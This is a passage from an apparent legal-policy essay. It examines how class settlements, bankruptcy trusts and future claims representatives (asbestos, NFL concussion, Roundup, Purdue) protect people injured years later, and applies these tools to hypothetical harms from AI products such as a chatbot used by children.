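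Suppose the developer in the example has only $120 million. Without a settlement, the 100 people who are already ill sue first and win $1 million each. That leaves $20 million for everyone who falls ill later, the same amount they would get under Deal B, and legal costs would probably reduce it. So even the unfair settlement leaves future claimants no worse off than litigation would.

The asbestos companies' later bankruptcies give this argument some support. Armstrong World Industries and United States Gypsum, two of the 20 companies in *Amchem*, filed for bankruptcy within about four years of the ruling. Fibreboard and the company that had bought it also filed, in October 2000. But the backup agreement with Fibreboard's insurers was already final when the Supreme Court rejected the class settlement, so $2 billion was still available for claims.

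The comparison with litigation shows that future claimants may need a settlement, but not that they should accept any settlement better than nothing. Deal A would have paid them three times as much as Deal B from the same $120 million, so a negotiator who acted only for them would have had a reason to ask for Deal A.

### Applying the tests to AI

The user in the chatbot case is the easiest of the four victims to include in a class because she has already used the product and account records identify her. The court could create a subclass of healthy people who used the chatbot as children, with its own lawyer and a named plaintiff from the group. A parent or guardian would have to act for anyone still under 18. The developer's terms of use may forbid class actions, but the developer could waive that term to settle.

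Common questions would be more likely to predominate if the members blamed the lack of an age check, which affected all of them in much the same way, than if they blamed harmful conversations, which differed from one child to the next. A settlement would not remove this difficulty, because *Amchem* requires the court to examine the questions that existed before the parties settled.

The court would also need to know how much money the subclass needs. Raskolnikov argues that a settlement covering all future claims makes sense only once there are reasonable estimates of how many there will be, when they will arrive and how many will be large. Asbestos lawyers had two decades of claims to study, but three years after a chatbot's deployment, there might be no confirmed case of an illness that takes eight years to appear. A $500 million fund based on an estimate of 500 illnesses costing $1 million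 each could pay only a quarter of each person's loss if 2,000 people became ill.

In the code case, the patient already relies on the device but does not know that a model wrote part of its software. A court could define a class of people whose devices contain the model's code, but without records of which devices those are, she would not know she belonged to it, like the asbestos workers who never knew they had been exposed. If she received the device after the settlement, a class defined by past exposure would not include her.

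The victims in the open-weights case have had no contact with the model. Raskolnikov calls people in this position "far" future claimants. A lawyer could write a definition that covers them, such as "everyone whom a copy of these weights ever injures", but nobody could say on the day of the settlement who belonged to the class. A named plaintiff must be a member of the class, and nobody could show that she was one. The judge could not compare the members' claims either, because those claims would depend on an attack that had not happened.

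The asbestos cases offer a partial precedent for including people who do not exist yet. Fibreboard's class covered workers' future spouses and children, and the Supreme Court mentioned claimants "not yet born" when it called for subclasses. But each of those relatives would be connected to a worker who had already been exposed to the company's asbestos. The Agent Orange class was narrower and covered children only if they were born before 1984. The attack's victims have no similar connection to anyone the court could identify in advance.

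The child in the fertility case falls between these examples. Courts already sometimes appoint a guardian to protect unborn heirs in disputes over a family trust, but there the family and the property are known. A guardian might be able to act for the future children of couples who have already taken the drug, but not for a child whose parents have yet to meet.

Any attempt to bind these people in federal court would also face the concrete-injury requirement in *TransUnion*, since someone who has never encountered a product has no such injury from it. Public Citizen made a similar objection on behalf of the Agent Orange veterans, even though they had already been exposed. The Supreme Court avoided the issue in both asbestos cases by rejecting the classes on other grounds.

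For now, a class settlement is very unlikely to take away the right of the attack's victims, or of the unborn child, to sue. A developer could still set aside money for them and let them choose between the fund and a lawsuit when they are hurt. But the developer could not be sure this would end their claims, so it would probably offer them much less than it would pay to end every claim for good.

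## Class settlements that do cover future claimants

US courts have approved a few class settlements that bind people who were not yet hurt. *Bowling v. Pfizer* (1992) concerned an artificial heart valve that occasionally broke, often killing the patient. A federal judge in Ohio approved a settlement for tens of thousands of people whose valves were still working. The settlement paid for medical consultations and for research into detecting weak valves before they failed. A patient whose valve later broke could accept compensation under the settlement or pursue her own claim.

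That judge had an easier task than the asbestos judges. Every class member already had one of the valves, surgeons had recorded the operations, and the main danger was a single, recognisable event. A settlement with retired American football players shared some of these advantages, and it also had to satisfy *Amchem*.

### The NFL's promise to retired players

In 2011, retired players began suing the National Football League (NFL), accusing it of hiding the danger of repeated blows to the head. Judge Anita Brody of the federal court in Philadelphia approved a settlement in 2015. It covers more than 20,000 men who had retired by July 2014, most of whom had no diagnosis.

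Players with a diagnosis and players without one formed separate subclasses, each with its own lawyer and named plaintiff. Kevin Turner, who had the fatal nerve disease ALS, represented the diagnosed players, and Shawn Wooden, who had no diagnosis, represented the others.

A player who develops one of the listed diseases receives an award from a fixed schedule and does not have to prove that football caused the disease. The largest award is $5 million, for ALS. For Alzheimer's disease, the award falls from $3.5 million for a player diagnosed before 45 to $50,000 for one diagnosed at 80 or older. Players with fewer than five seasons receive less. The awards can rise with inflation by up to 2.5% a year, and the programme lasts 65 years, long enough to cover almost everyone in the class for life.

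The first version of the settlement, in 2013, capped the money for awards at $675 million. Brody refused preliminary approval because she doubted that the money would last, and the NFL agreed to remove the cap. This largely ended the competition for money between the two subclasses, because paying a sick player in 2017 no longer reduces the money available for a player diagnosed in 2060. In the earlier choice between Deal A and Deal B, the extra money for people who were already ill came from those who would fall ill later.

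The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the settlement in 2016. Objectors compared it to *Amchem*, but the judges pointed to the separate lawyers, the uncapped fund and the adjustment for inflation. Healthy players also benefited immediately, because the NFL paid $75 million for baseline neurological examinations. Notice was simpler too, since retired players knew they had played in the NFL and the danger of concussions was by then national news. Only about 1% of the class opted out.

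A 65-year promise to compensate people protects future claimants only if the organisation that made it can keep paying. The NFL has long television contracts and wealthy member clubs, so its promise is much safer than one from a technology startup.

### Illnesses the NFL settlement left out

The schedule covered chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease linked to repeated head injuries, only for players who died with it before final approval in April 2015. Their families could receive up to $4 million. Doctors can diagnose CTE with certainty only after death, so players still alive at approval could not qualify. If they die with CTE, their families receive nothing for the CTE itself, although the settlement ended the players' claims.

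Objectors considered this the settlement's worst defect. The Third Circuit accepted it because research on CTE was at an early stage and many players with the disease would qualify through dementia or another listed illness. The judges also accepted the exclusion of depression and other mood disorders. These are common among people who never played football, so a player would struggle to prove that football had caused his. The two sides must discuss new science at least every ten years, but the NFL does not have to agree to any change.

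Another problem emerged only when players began to file claims. Doctors testing for dementia often used scoring norms that assumed Black men had started with lower cognitive ability, so a Black player had to score lower than a white player to qualify. Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, two retired players, challenged the practice in 2020, and the parties agreed the next year to stop adjusting scores for race. A lawyer who stopped representing the undiagnosed players once the settlement was approved could not have protected them from this, so future claimants need someone to act for them for as long as the programme runs.

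### Two failed plans for Roundup users

The people exposed to Roundup are far harder to count than retired players. Farm workers and gardeners across the country have used the weedkiller since Monsanto introduced it in 1974. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and inherited thousands of lawsuits alleging that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Scientists still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* notes that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer when people use it as directed.

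In June 2020, Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion, most of it for existing Roundup lawsuits. It also wanted to bind Roundup users who had not sued, including healthy ones. *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2020) asked the federal court in San Francisco to appoint lawyers for the class and for subclasses. Under the plan, a panel of scientists would decide whether Roundup could cause the cancer at issue, and a finding that it could not would defeat the claims of everyone in the class.

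Judge Vince Chhabria, who oversees the federal Roundup cases, doubted that the parties could lawfully take this question away from judges and juries. He also asked how a panel's conclusion could bind people who would fall ill after the science had changed. The parties withdrew the plan in July.

They returned in February 2021 with a plan worth up to $2 billion over an initial four years, according to *Plaintiffs Announce Proposed $2 Billion Class Settlement in Monsanto Roundup™ Injury Litigation*, an announcement by Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that proposed it. According to *Roundup Class Settlement* (2021), people with the cancer could receive up to $200,000, or more in extraordinary circumstances, but those diagnosed before 2015 could receive no more than $10,000. The panel's findings would no longer bind anyone but would be admissible in later trials.

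Chhabria refused this plan too, in *Pretrial Order No. 235* (2021). He objected that the compensation programme might last only four years, while the cancer can take 10 to 15 years to appear. A healthy gardener could therefore miss the payments and still be bound by the other terms. She would have given up punitive damages, which juries had awarded in the early trials, and faced a scientific panel that Monsanto wanted because it had been losing the argument over causation. He thought the plan helped Monsanto much more than it helped users who were still healthy.

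### The Missouri settlement

Bayer tried again in a different court. On 17 February 2026, five Roundup users sued Monsanto in state court in St. Louis and filed a finished settlement with the lawsuit. Judge Timothy Boyer gave *King v. Monsanto* preliminary approval on 4 March. The class left out people whose claims were already before Chhabria, unless they dropped those claims and asked to join.

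By then, according to *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026), Monsanto had won 13 trials and lost 11, out of more than 52,000 lawsuits filed since 2015. At that rate, very few plaintiffs would reach a jury.

Monsanto would pay up to $7.25 billion over 17 to 21 years. The settlement website's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out nine tiers of awards. A farm worker diagnosed with a fast-growing lymphoma before 60 would receive $165,000 on average. A home gardener with the same diagnosis at the same age would receive $40,000, and anyone diagnosed at 78 or older would receive $10,000. The same tiers apply to people who are ill now and people who fall ill later, though present claimants have some other advantages, such as faster payment for some of those who had already sued.

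The class includes only people exposed before 17 February 2026, and it excludes bystanders who had no reason to know that the product was a weedkiller. This avoids part of the notice problem in *Amchem*, where some class members did not know they had been exposed. Each class member's options depend on when she was diagnosed.

| Date of diagnosis | Position of a person who stayed in the class |
|---|---|
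| Before 2020, with no lawsuit or agreement to extend the deadline | Usually receives nothing and cannot sue |
| 2020 to 4 March 2026 | Can claim an award but cannot reject it |
| After 4 March 2026 and before the 16th annual payment | Can claim an award, or reject it and sue without punitive damages |
| After the 16th annual payment | Recovers the full right to sue |

If the settlement becomes final in 2027, the 16th annual payment will fall in 2043. Someone diagnosed in 2044 could sue as if she had never been in the class. That answers one of Chhabria's objections to the earlier plan, and it avoids the result in *Stephenson*, where veterans who fell ill after the fund closed had lost their rights and received nothing in return. But a statute of repose might bar her claim, because she would have last used the product decades earlier.

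The right to reject an award is a back-end opt-out, but a claimant must first apply for an additional award for extraordinary circumstances and ask the administrator to reconsider the amount. Rejecting an award can also reduce the money available to others. Once more than 500 people have rejected their awards, Monsanto can deduct 1.25 times a rejected award from its payments if the person sues, and 3.75 times the award if the case comes within 90 days of trial. For an award of $105,000, the deductions are about $131,000 and $394,000.

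Monsanto's total payments are capped, unlike the NFL's, so late claimants bear some of the risk that more people fall ill than the money can cover. If money runs short after the 16th payment, Monsanto may have to pay for up to four more years, but only for people exposed at work. Home gardeners still waiting for an award would have to sue and could not recover punitive damages.

The settlement also protects only partly against inflation. Awards may rise by up to 2.5% a year from the fifth year of payments. If inflation is 3% a year, an award of $165,000 would grow to about $222,000 by the 16th payment but buy only what $138,000 buys when the settlement becomes final. Without any adjustment, the award would buy only what $103,000 buys at that date.

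A separate $1 billion security fund would protect the class if Monsanto went bankrupt and stopped paying. Annual payments range from $250 million to $550 million, so the fund could cover about two to four of them.

### The case against the settlement

Dozens of people objected to the Roundup settlement, according to STL.News' *$7.25B Roundup Deal Faces Crucial St. Louis Test* (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the advocacy group Public Justice asked whether healthy users had received adequate notice, a real chance to opt out and independent representation.

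The settlement gave people without a diagnosis two lawyers of their own, Eric Holland and Michael Ketchmark. But both were also among the six lawyers representing the whole class, whose fees come from the settlement fund. They were therefore less independent than lawyers who represented only people who are still well would be. In *Court approves $7B Roundup cancer settlement*, Pamela King (2026) reports that Holland called the agreement fair and said it removed the legal uncertainties that victims faced.

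Other objectors complained that the lawyers behind the deal would receive $675 million while cancer patients received little, according to The New Lede's *Battle over $7.25 bln Roundup settlement takes a new turn as Supreme*. Boyer eventually approved $600 million for the lawyers, about 8% of the maximum fund. That share is not unusual, since lawyers often take a third of an individual award, but class members who hire their own lawyers must pay them as well. In Iowa Public Radio's *A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement* (2026), Bill Billings, a class member from Iowa who was diagnosed in 2024 and had lost a year of work to the disease, said he did not regard the settlement as a win.

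Gerson Smoger, a lawyer opposing the deal, told Boyer in September that it bound future claimants for decades without punitive damages while Roundup stayed on sale. The settlement doesn't cover people who first use Roundup after February 2026, so Bayer still has a reason to protect them. But further use could increase the risk to people already in the class. Bayer has removed glyphosate from its home garden products, but not from those it sells to farmers.

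Chhabria also expressed "grave concerns" at a hearing in April about whether the Missouri settlement could properly deal with future claims outside that state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has ‘Grave Concerns’ About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026). He was especially worried about users who had not yet developed cancer.

In the main precedent, *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state court may bind class members elsewhere who seek money, even if they have no connection with the state, as long as they receive notice, a chance to take part, a right to opt out and adequate representation. A healthy gardener in Oregon might receive a class action notice from St. Louis and throw it away. In *Amchem*, the Supreme Court left open whether someone in her position has had a real opportunity to opt out.

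The objectors moved the case to federal court in May, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in June because only a defendant may do that. The objectors appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, according to *Final arguments in Monsanto's $7.25 billion Roundup settlement were heard September 14*, a 2026 post by Interest of Justice, a group campaigning against Roundup.

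The lawyers who negotiated the settlement answered that plaintiffs might otherwise wait indefinitely and receive nothing. One of them was Christopher Seeger, who had also led the negotiations for the NFL players. Boyer granted final approval on 20 November 2026. WFTV reports that he called the average payments "fair and adequate" in his judgment and saw a risk of bankruptcy if he rejected the deal. Missouri's class action rule requires adequate representation, as the federal rule does, so approving the class meant rejecting the argument that healthy users had lacked it.

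The approval can still be appealed, and Bayer said an appeal would pause further payments, according to dpa-AFX's *Court Approves Roundup Settlement As Bayers Advances Strategy To Contain Litigation* (2026). Even a final judgment might not end the dispute. If the gardener in Oregon falls ill in 2036, she could sue there and argue, like the veterans in *Stephenson*, that nobody had represented her adequately. Her argument would be weaker than theirs because she had separate lawyers in the negotiations and could still claim from the fund.

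### How the Supreme Court made opting out less valuable

Roundup users had to opt out of the class settlement by 4 June 2026. On 25 June, the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal pesticide law bars lawsuits claiming that Roundup's label should have warned of cancer, because states may not add to the warnings that federal law requires. Most Roundup lawsuits had relied mainly on that claim.

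A person who opted out could still argue that Monsanto had designed Roundup badly, acted negligently or committed fraud. But in October, the jury in the first trial after *Durnell* unanimously rejected all three arguments, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). The verdict made a lawsuit look riskier, though later juries may decide differently.

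Suppose a 65-year-old landscaper could take $105,000 from the settlement or sue for $1.5 million. Leaving aside costs and delay, suing is better only if her chance of winning is above 7%. Before *Durnell*, plaintiffs had won 46% of Roundup trials, although lawyers may have taken unusually strong cases to trial. Afterwards, nobody could say with confidence that her chance was still above 7%.

She had to choose before she knew how the Supreme Court would rule. If she had opted out and then regretted it, she could have returned only with Monsanto's consent or a court order. Before it won in the Supreme Court, Monsanto had promised money to the people who stayed in the class, so the settlement protected them against that loss.

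Interest of Justice quotes Bayer's February announcement, which called the settlement and the Supreme Court case "independently necessary and mutually reinforcing". Bayer expected a victory in the case to largely foreclose the claims of people who opted out of the settlement. Monsanto could also withdraw if too many people opted out, but the details were in a confidential exhibit, so a person deciding whether to opt out could not tell how many departures would allow Monsanto to withdraw.

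*Durnell* also reduced the value of the right to sue that healthy users would regain later. A woman who rejects her award in 2035 must sue under the law as it stands then, even if it has changed since her lawyers negotiated that right. Goldfarb, a lawyer writing in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement*, points out that the ruling did not resolve whether the parties had assembled the class merely to contain Monsanto's liability.

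### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The best-known class settlement with an AI developer covers no future claims. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of Claude for downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. Judge William Alsup would not give preliminary approval until the parties had produced a final list of those works.

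The release of claims covers only the listed works and only what Anthropic had done with them by 25 August 2025. It does not cover later training or the models' outputs, so an author whose book Claude copies in 2028 can still sue over that copying.

Anthropic could accept these limits because the downloading was over and both sides could count the books. A chatbot company could settle in the same way with users who are already ill and leave everyone else free to sue, but it would be spending money now and reserving none for people who become ill later.

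### Using these protections in the chatbot case

The chatbot case is the closest of the four to the NFL's, because both the developer and the former users know who was exposed. The user is 16 at the time of the settlement and falls ill five years later.

Unlike Holland and Ketchmark, the lawyer for healthy former users should have no role in representing users who are already ill. The court could keep her in office until the programme closes and pay her from a separate budget, so that she could challenge unfair tests such as those that disadvantaged Black players.

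She would have more trouble agreeing on a list of illnesses than the players' lawyer did. Doctors already knew the diseases in the NFL schedule, but in 2030 they might not know which psychiatric illnesses childhood chatbot use can cause. The NFL also refused to pay for mood disorders, and courts accepted its reasons, which would apply equally to many illnesses chatbot users might develop. A schedule could start with a few diagnoses and let an independent panel add others, but then the developer could not estimate how much it would have to pay.

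Indexing would make a modest difference to someone who waits five years. At 3% inflation, a fixed award of $100,000 would be worth about $86,000 in 2030 money when that person fell ill. The Roundup formula, which allows no increase before the fifth year, would raise that only to about $88,000. A user who falls ill at 40 would need full indexing from the start.

The back-end opt-out would be more valuable to her than to most Roundup users because her parents decided for her when she was 16. At 21 she could make her own choice, knowing her illness and the size of the award. She would need evidence to sue, so the settlement would have to require the developer to keep her conversations until her right to opt out expired, with strict limits on who could read them. It should also pause the deadlines for suing while she waits.

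Reserved money matters most if the developer is a startup. An uncapped promise like the NFL's would be worth little from a company that might close in 2033, and Monsanto's security fund would cover only a few years of payments. The court could instead require the developer to put cash, on the day of approval, into a trust that its creditors cannot reach. If the developer did not have enough cash, the court would have to weigh a smaller fund against the risk of bankruptcy.

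The Roundup agreement includes a form for an annual notice, which would also suit chatbot users well. The developer could contact them when they turned 18 and every year after that, if it kept their addresses up to date. It would have to tell them plainly that if they become ill and never claim, they may receive nothing and lose the right to sue. Chhabria wanted a similarly blunt notice in an earlier settlement for people who had overpaid for Roundup, although those people kept their right to sue if they later developed cancer. He wanted the notice to "scream from the mountaintops" that they could still do so, according to Courthouse News' *Roundup settlement of up to $45 million wins final approval*.

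### Why the other three cases do not fit

The NFL and Roundup settlements both cover people exposed to the danger before a fixed date, and the Roundup class also requires that they had some reason to know about it. The patient in the code case would meet the first condition but not the second, unless the device maker's records showed which devices contained the model's code. With such records, a class of identified device users would resemble the one in *Bowling*.

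The victims in the open-weights case also fail the first condition. A person who buys her first bottle of Roundup in 2027 is outside the Missouri class, and the attack's victims are in the same position when the developer settles in 2030. The parties also could not write a useful schedule for them, because an attack might shut down a hospital, empty bank accounts or release a dangerous germ, and no list of diagnoses or average awards could cover all of these.

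The Roundup settlement covers class members' children, but only for losses that follow from a parent's illness, and all the relatives together receive 1% of that parent's award. The child in the fertility case would be claiming for her own injury, and her parents may be healthy. The parties could add a term covering the future children of people who had already taken the drug, but they could not copy it from the Roundup agreement.

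## Bankruptcy, dissolution and the future claims representative

Creditors in a bankruptcy cannot opt out the way members of a class action usually can, and one court divides what the company owns among all of them. A person whose injury appears years after deployment therefore needs to know whether the law treats her as a creditor, and whether anyone argued for her share.

### How a company's end can extinguish a claim

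A large US company in financial trouble usually files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it keep operating while it negotiates a plan for paying its creditors. If the court confirms the plan and the company stays in business, the company receives a discharge, which cancels the debts that arose before confirmation except what the plan promises to pay. A creditor with a $1 million claim might receive $100,000 and lose the right to sue for the rest.

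A company that sells all its assets and closes receives no discharge in bankruptcy. The claims against it still exist legally, but nobody can collect on them once it has distributed its money.

A company in Chapter 11 can also sell its business "free and clear" of claims. Its creditors share the price, and the buyer takes the business without the lawsuits. Outside bankruptcy, an injured person can sometimes sue the buyer as the seller's successor, for example if the buyer is really the same company under a new name. A bankruptcy sale order can block such a suit. Buyers pay more for this protection, so the creditors receive more. Someone who is hurt after the creditors have been paid may have no one left to sue.

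A company that can pay its debts may instead dissolve under state law. It pays what it owes, gives the remaining money to its shareholders and ceases to exist.

Tort victims also rank low among creditors. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $60 million. A bank takes $25 million that it lent against the developer's computers, and the lawyers and advisers who run the case take $10 million. Everyone else, including the people the developer injured, shares the remaining $25 million. If their claims total $250 million, each receives ten cents on the dollar.

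### The Johns-Manville trust

Johns-Manville, the largest US maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its current bills, but it faced about 16,000 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. A plan that covered only existing lawsuits would have left the company facing the later ones after it emerged from bankruptcy. The court therefore appointed a lawyer, Leon Silverman, to act for people who would fall ill later. Someone in this role is now called a future claims representative.

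The plan took effect in 1988 and created a trust to pay present and future asbestos claims. A court order called a channelling injunction sent those claims to the trust and barred suits against the company. The trust received cash, insurance money and a large block of Manville's shares, so people who fell ill later would benefit if the business recovered.

At first the trust paid every claim at its full settlement value, roughly in the order people filed. Forecasters had expected about 100,000 claims over the trust's life, but more than that arrived within a few years. By 1990 the trust was running out of cash. Judge Weinstein, who had overseen the Agent Orange settlement, halted most payments while the parties redesigned the trust.

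| Period | Share of a claim's value that the trust paid |
|---|---|
| 1988 to 1990 | 100% |
| From 1995 | 10% |
| From 2001 | 5% |
| From 2008 | 7.5% |
| After later cuts | 5.1% |

The trust's schedule has valued a typical mesothelioma claim at $350,000 since 2002. The trust pays 5.1% of that value, so the patient receives $17,850. Silverman had won future claimants the right to claim from the trust. But the plan had committed the trust to paying everyone in full, so the trust did not hold back enough money for future claimants.

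### Section 524(g)

In 1994, Congress added section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code. It authorises injunctions like Manville's, but only for asbestos.

The company must show that it will probably face substantial future demands, that nobody can determine their number, size or timing, and that lawsuits over them would threaten the fair treatment of everyone with a claim. The court appoints a representative for the people who may make those demands. The company then sets up a trust, funds it at least partly with its own securities, and promises further payments. The trust must own a majority of the voting shares of the company or an affiliate, or have the right to take them in specified circumstances.

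At least 75% of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan. The court must also find reasonable assurance that the trust will value and pay similar present and future claims in substantially the same manner. The court can then issue an injunction that protects the company and certain related parties, such as its insurers, even from claims by people who do not yet know they will fall ill.

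Future claimants have no vote. Present claimants would vote more readily for Deal B in the earlier example, which favoured them, than for the equal split in Deal A. The duty to treat similar claims alike is meant to prevent such a plan, but a company can try to get around it.

Before filing for bankruptcy in 2003, the boiler maker Combustion Engineering set up a trust to pay many of its present claimants, some of whom received as much as 95% of their claims' value. The company left a small part of each claim unpaid so that these claimants could still vote on the bankruptcy plan. In 2004 the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind bankruptcy courts in Delaware, threw out the plan's approval. It was concerned that the company had arranged the vote and that the trust and the plan together treated future claimants worse than those the trust had paid.

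### What a wrong forecast costs

Even trustees who intend to pay everyone equally have to guess how many people will claim. Suppose a trust has $100 million and each claim is worth $200,000. There are 500 present claimants, and experts expect 1,500 more. The claims should total $400 million, so the trust pays 25%, or $50,000 each. The 500 present claimants receive $25 million, which leaves $75 million for the 1,500 expected later.

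If 3,500 people claim later instead of 1,500, their claims are worth $700 million and the trust can pay them about 11%, or $21,400 each. This assumes the trustees discover the mistake before paying any of them.

| What happens | Each present claimant | Each later claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 claim later, as forecast | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3,500 claim later, and the trust cuts its payments at once | $50,000 | $21,400 |
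| 3,500 claim later, and the trust notices only after paying 1,500 of them | $50,000 | $50,000 for the first 1,500 and nothing for the other 2,000 |
| The trust expects 3,500 from the start | $25,000 | $25,000 |

A trust can reduce this risk by paying less at first, because it can add to a payment more easily than take one back. If it started at 10%, each present claimant would receive $20,000. Once it was clear that only 1,500 more people would claim, the trust could send each of those first claimants another $30,000. But some of them would have died by then, and a patient with a fatal illness may need the money sooner.

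Investment returns would enlarge the fund and inflation would reduce its value, but neither would correct a forecast that was wrong by more than half. Asbestos trusts have made such mistakes even with decades of medical records, which a trust for chatbot users would lack.

### Who chooses the representative

Section 524(g) requires the court to appoint a future claims representative but does not specify who should nominate one. The company usually proposes a candidate, often someone it has been negotiating with since before it filed for bankruptcy. The company also pays the representative's fees. A small group of lawyers has done the job repeatedly, and a lawyer who bargains too hard for future claimants may worry that the next company will propose someone else.

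The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, has argued in several cases that judges should consider other candidates for future claims representative instead of deferring to the company's choice. The usual defence of deferring is that the job requires experience that few people have.

The leading decision is *In re Imerys Talc America* (2022). Imerys supplied talc and filed for bankruptcy in Delaware after thousands of people blamed its product for their cancers. It proposed James Patton, a lawyer who had represented future claimants in other cases, as the future claims representative. Some of its insurers, which might have had to pay the claims, objected because his law firm was representing them in a separate dispute. The future claimants, whose interests were at stake, were not in court to object.

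The Third Circuit upheld Patton's appointment but required more of a representative than having no financial ties to the company. The representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, give undivided loyalty to future claimants and be able to advocate for them effectively, much like a court-appointed guardian for a child.

Companies may still nominate candidates under this standard. A judge can check candidates' conflicts of interest more easily than their willingness to refuse a bad deal. Asking the US Trustee for a list of names would reduce the company's influence, though the company would still pay whoever the judge chose.

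No provision requires a future claims representative outside asbestos cases, but courts have appointed one under their general powers. The US arm of Takata filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in 2017, after its airbag inflators began bursting and killing drivers. The court appointed Roger Frankel to represent people the inflators would injure later. This is a useful precedent for the code case because both involve a hidden fault in a component the victim did not choose.

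### Who counts as a creditor

The Bankruptcy Code defines a claim as a right to payment, even if that right is disputed or depends on a future event. Courts have had to decide whether a healthy person has such a right.

Piper Aircraft, a maker of small planes, filed for bankruptcy in Florida in 1991. Tens of thousands of its planes were still flying, and some would crash because of defects. A prospective buyer wanted part of the sale price set aside for future victims, so the court appointed David Epstein to represent them. He filed a claim for $100 million. In 1995 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, held that a person had a claim only if she had some contact with Piper's product before the court confirmed the bankruptcy plan and Piper's liability rested on what it had done before bankruptcy. The court rejected Epstein's claim because nobody could identify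 the future victims or show that they had such contact.

*Grossman's* (2010) involved someone who had been exposed. Mary Van Brunt bought building materials from Grossman's, a home improvement chain, in 1977. The chain went through bankruptcy in 1997, and about ten years later she learned she had mesothelioma. The Third Circuit had previously held that such a claim arose only when state law would let the victim sue. In *Grossman's*, it held instead that a claim arises when a person is exposed, before the bankruptcy, to the product or other conduct that later injures her. In 2012, the court moved the cut-off for exposure to the confirmation of the bankruptcy plan.

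Suppose the developer in each of the four cases files for bankruptcy and a court confirms its plan on 1 March 2030, three years after deployment.

| Case | Creditor under *Piper*? | Creditor under *Grossman's*? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot case | Yes, because she used the chatbot | Yes, because she used the chatbot |
| Code case | Probably, if code inside another company's device counts as contact with the developer's product | Probably, because exposure to the developer's "other conduct" may be enough |
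| Open-weights case | No | No |
| Fertility case | No | Almost certainly not |

The patient in the code case would fail both tests if she received her device a month after the plan.

As a creditor, the chatbot user could receive a share of the developer's assets if someone asked for it on her behalf, but she could also lose her right to sue. The victims in the open-weights case keep their rights against a developer that reorganises and survives, but if it closes, they can sue only a company with no money. This is why Epstein wanted Piper's future victims to count as creditors.

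The Third Circuit said that, despite her exposure, a discharge could not bind Van Brunt unless she had received due process, and it sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether she had. The bankruptcy notices that Grossman's published in 1997 did not mention asbestos. An AI developer's notice would also be unlikely to mention an illness that doctors had not yet linked to chatbots.

### What a sale can cut off

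Due process also limits sales free of claims. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009 and sold its business to a new company, usually called New GM, within about six weeks. In 2014, New GM recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Owners sued, and New GM argued that the sale order protected it from claims against the old company.

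In *Motors Liquidation* (2016), the Second Circuit refused to enforce the sale order against owners of cars with the faulty switch because they had lost the chance to ask for better terms. The old company had told them about the sale only through published notices, although it knew or should have known about the defect and had their addresses, which carmakers must keep for recalls.

The court also held that the order did not cover New GM's own conduct after the sale, or claims by people who bought used cars after the sale and had no earlier contact with Old GM. An AI developer that knows its chatbot may harm children, and has their email addresses, would be in a similar position to Old GM. A developer that knows of no danger could argue that a published notice was enough.

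The code case resembles *In re Grumman Olson Industries* (2012). Grumman Olson made truck bodies and sold much of its business in bankruptcy in 2003. Five years later, a FedEx driver was hurt in a crash involving a truck Grumman Olson had built. A federal court in New York let her sue the buyer because she could not have known in 2003 that the sale would affect her, and nobody had represented people in her position.

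Buyers are still well protected from claims that people could have raised at the time. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* cites the Third Circuit's 2003 decision that American Airlines could buy TWA free of certain claims, including discrimination claims by TWA's employees.

### Releases for owners and business partners

Owners, investors and business partners of a bankrupt company often want protection from lawsuits too, and may offer money for it. Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, and took about $11 billion out of the company in the decade before its bankruptcy. They offered to pay up to $6 billion into its reorganization plan if the court barred opioid lawsuits against them, including suits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims.

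The Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy, and the majority found that the Code did not let a court release claims against them without the claimants' consent. The decision did not affect section 524(g), which still allows such releases in asbestos cases.

Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that the decision would hurt victims. More than 95% of the creditors who voted had supported the plan, and without the release the Sacklers had no duty to contribute the money. His argument is weaker for future claimants, because they did not vote and the money might be gone before they fell ill. The right to sue a wealthy third party may be the only asset they have left after the bankruptcy.

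The Court did not define consent. Some bankruptcy judges treat a creditor who ignores an opt-out form as having agreed, while others require her to agree explicitly. A person with no symptoms would probably ignore the form, so treating silence as consent could release her claims against a developer's founders without her noticing.

### Dissolving a solvent company

Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated, requires a dissolving company to provide for some future claimants before it pays its shareholders. The company must set aside enough for claims that, on the facts it knows, are likely to arise or become known within ten years of dissolution. The rule can therefore protect people who have not yet had contact with the product, whom *Piper* leaves out.

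The directors can set the reserve themselves or ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to approve it. If they go to court, the judge decides how much security is enough for claims likely to appear within five years, and can extend the period to ten. The judge may also appoint a guardian for the unknown claimants.

*In re RegO Company* (1992) involved a dissolved company that had made propane gas equipment, which can stay in use for decades and injure people who have never heard of its maker. Chancellor William Allen explained that directors might prefer the court process because a court's approval of the reserve protects them. If they set the reserve alone, a later judge may find it inadequate and hold them responsible.

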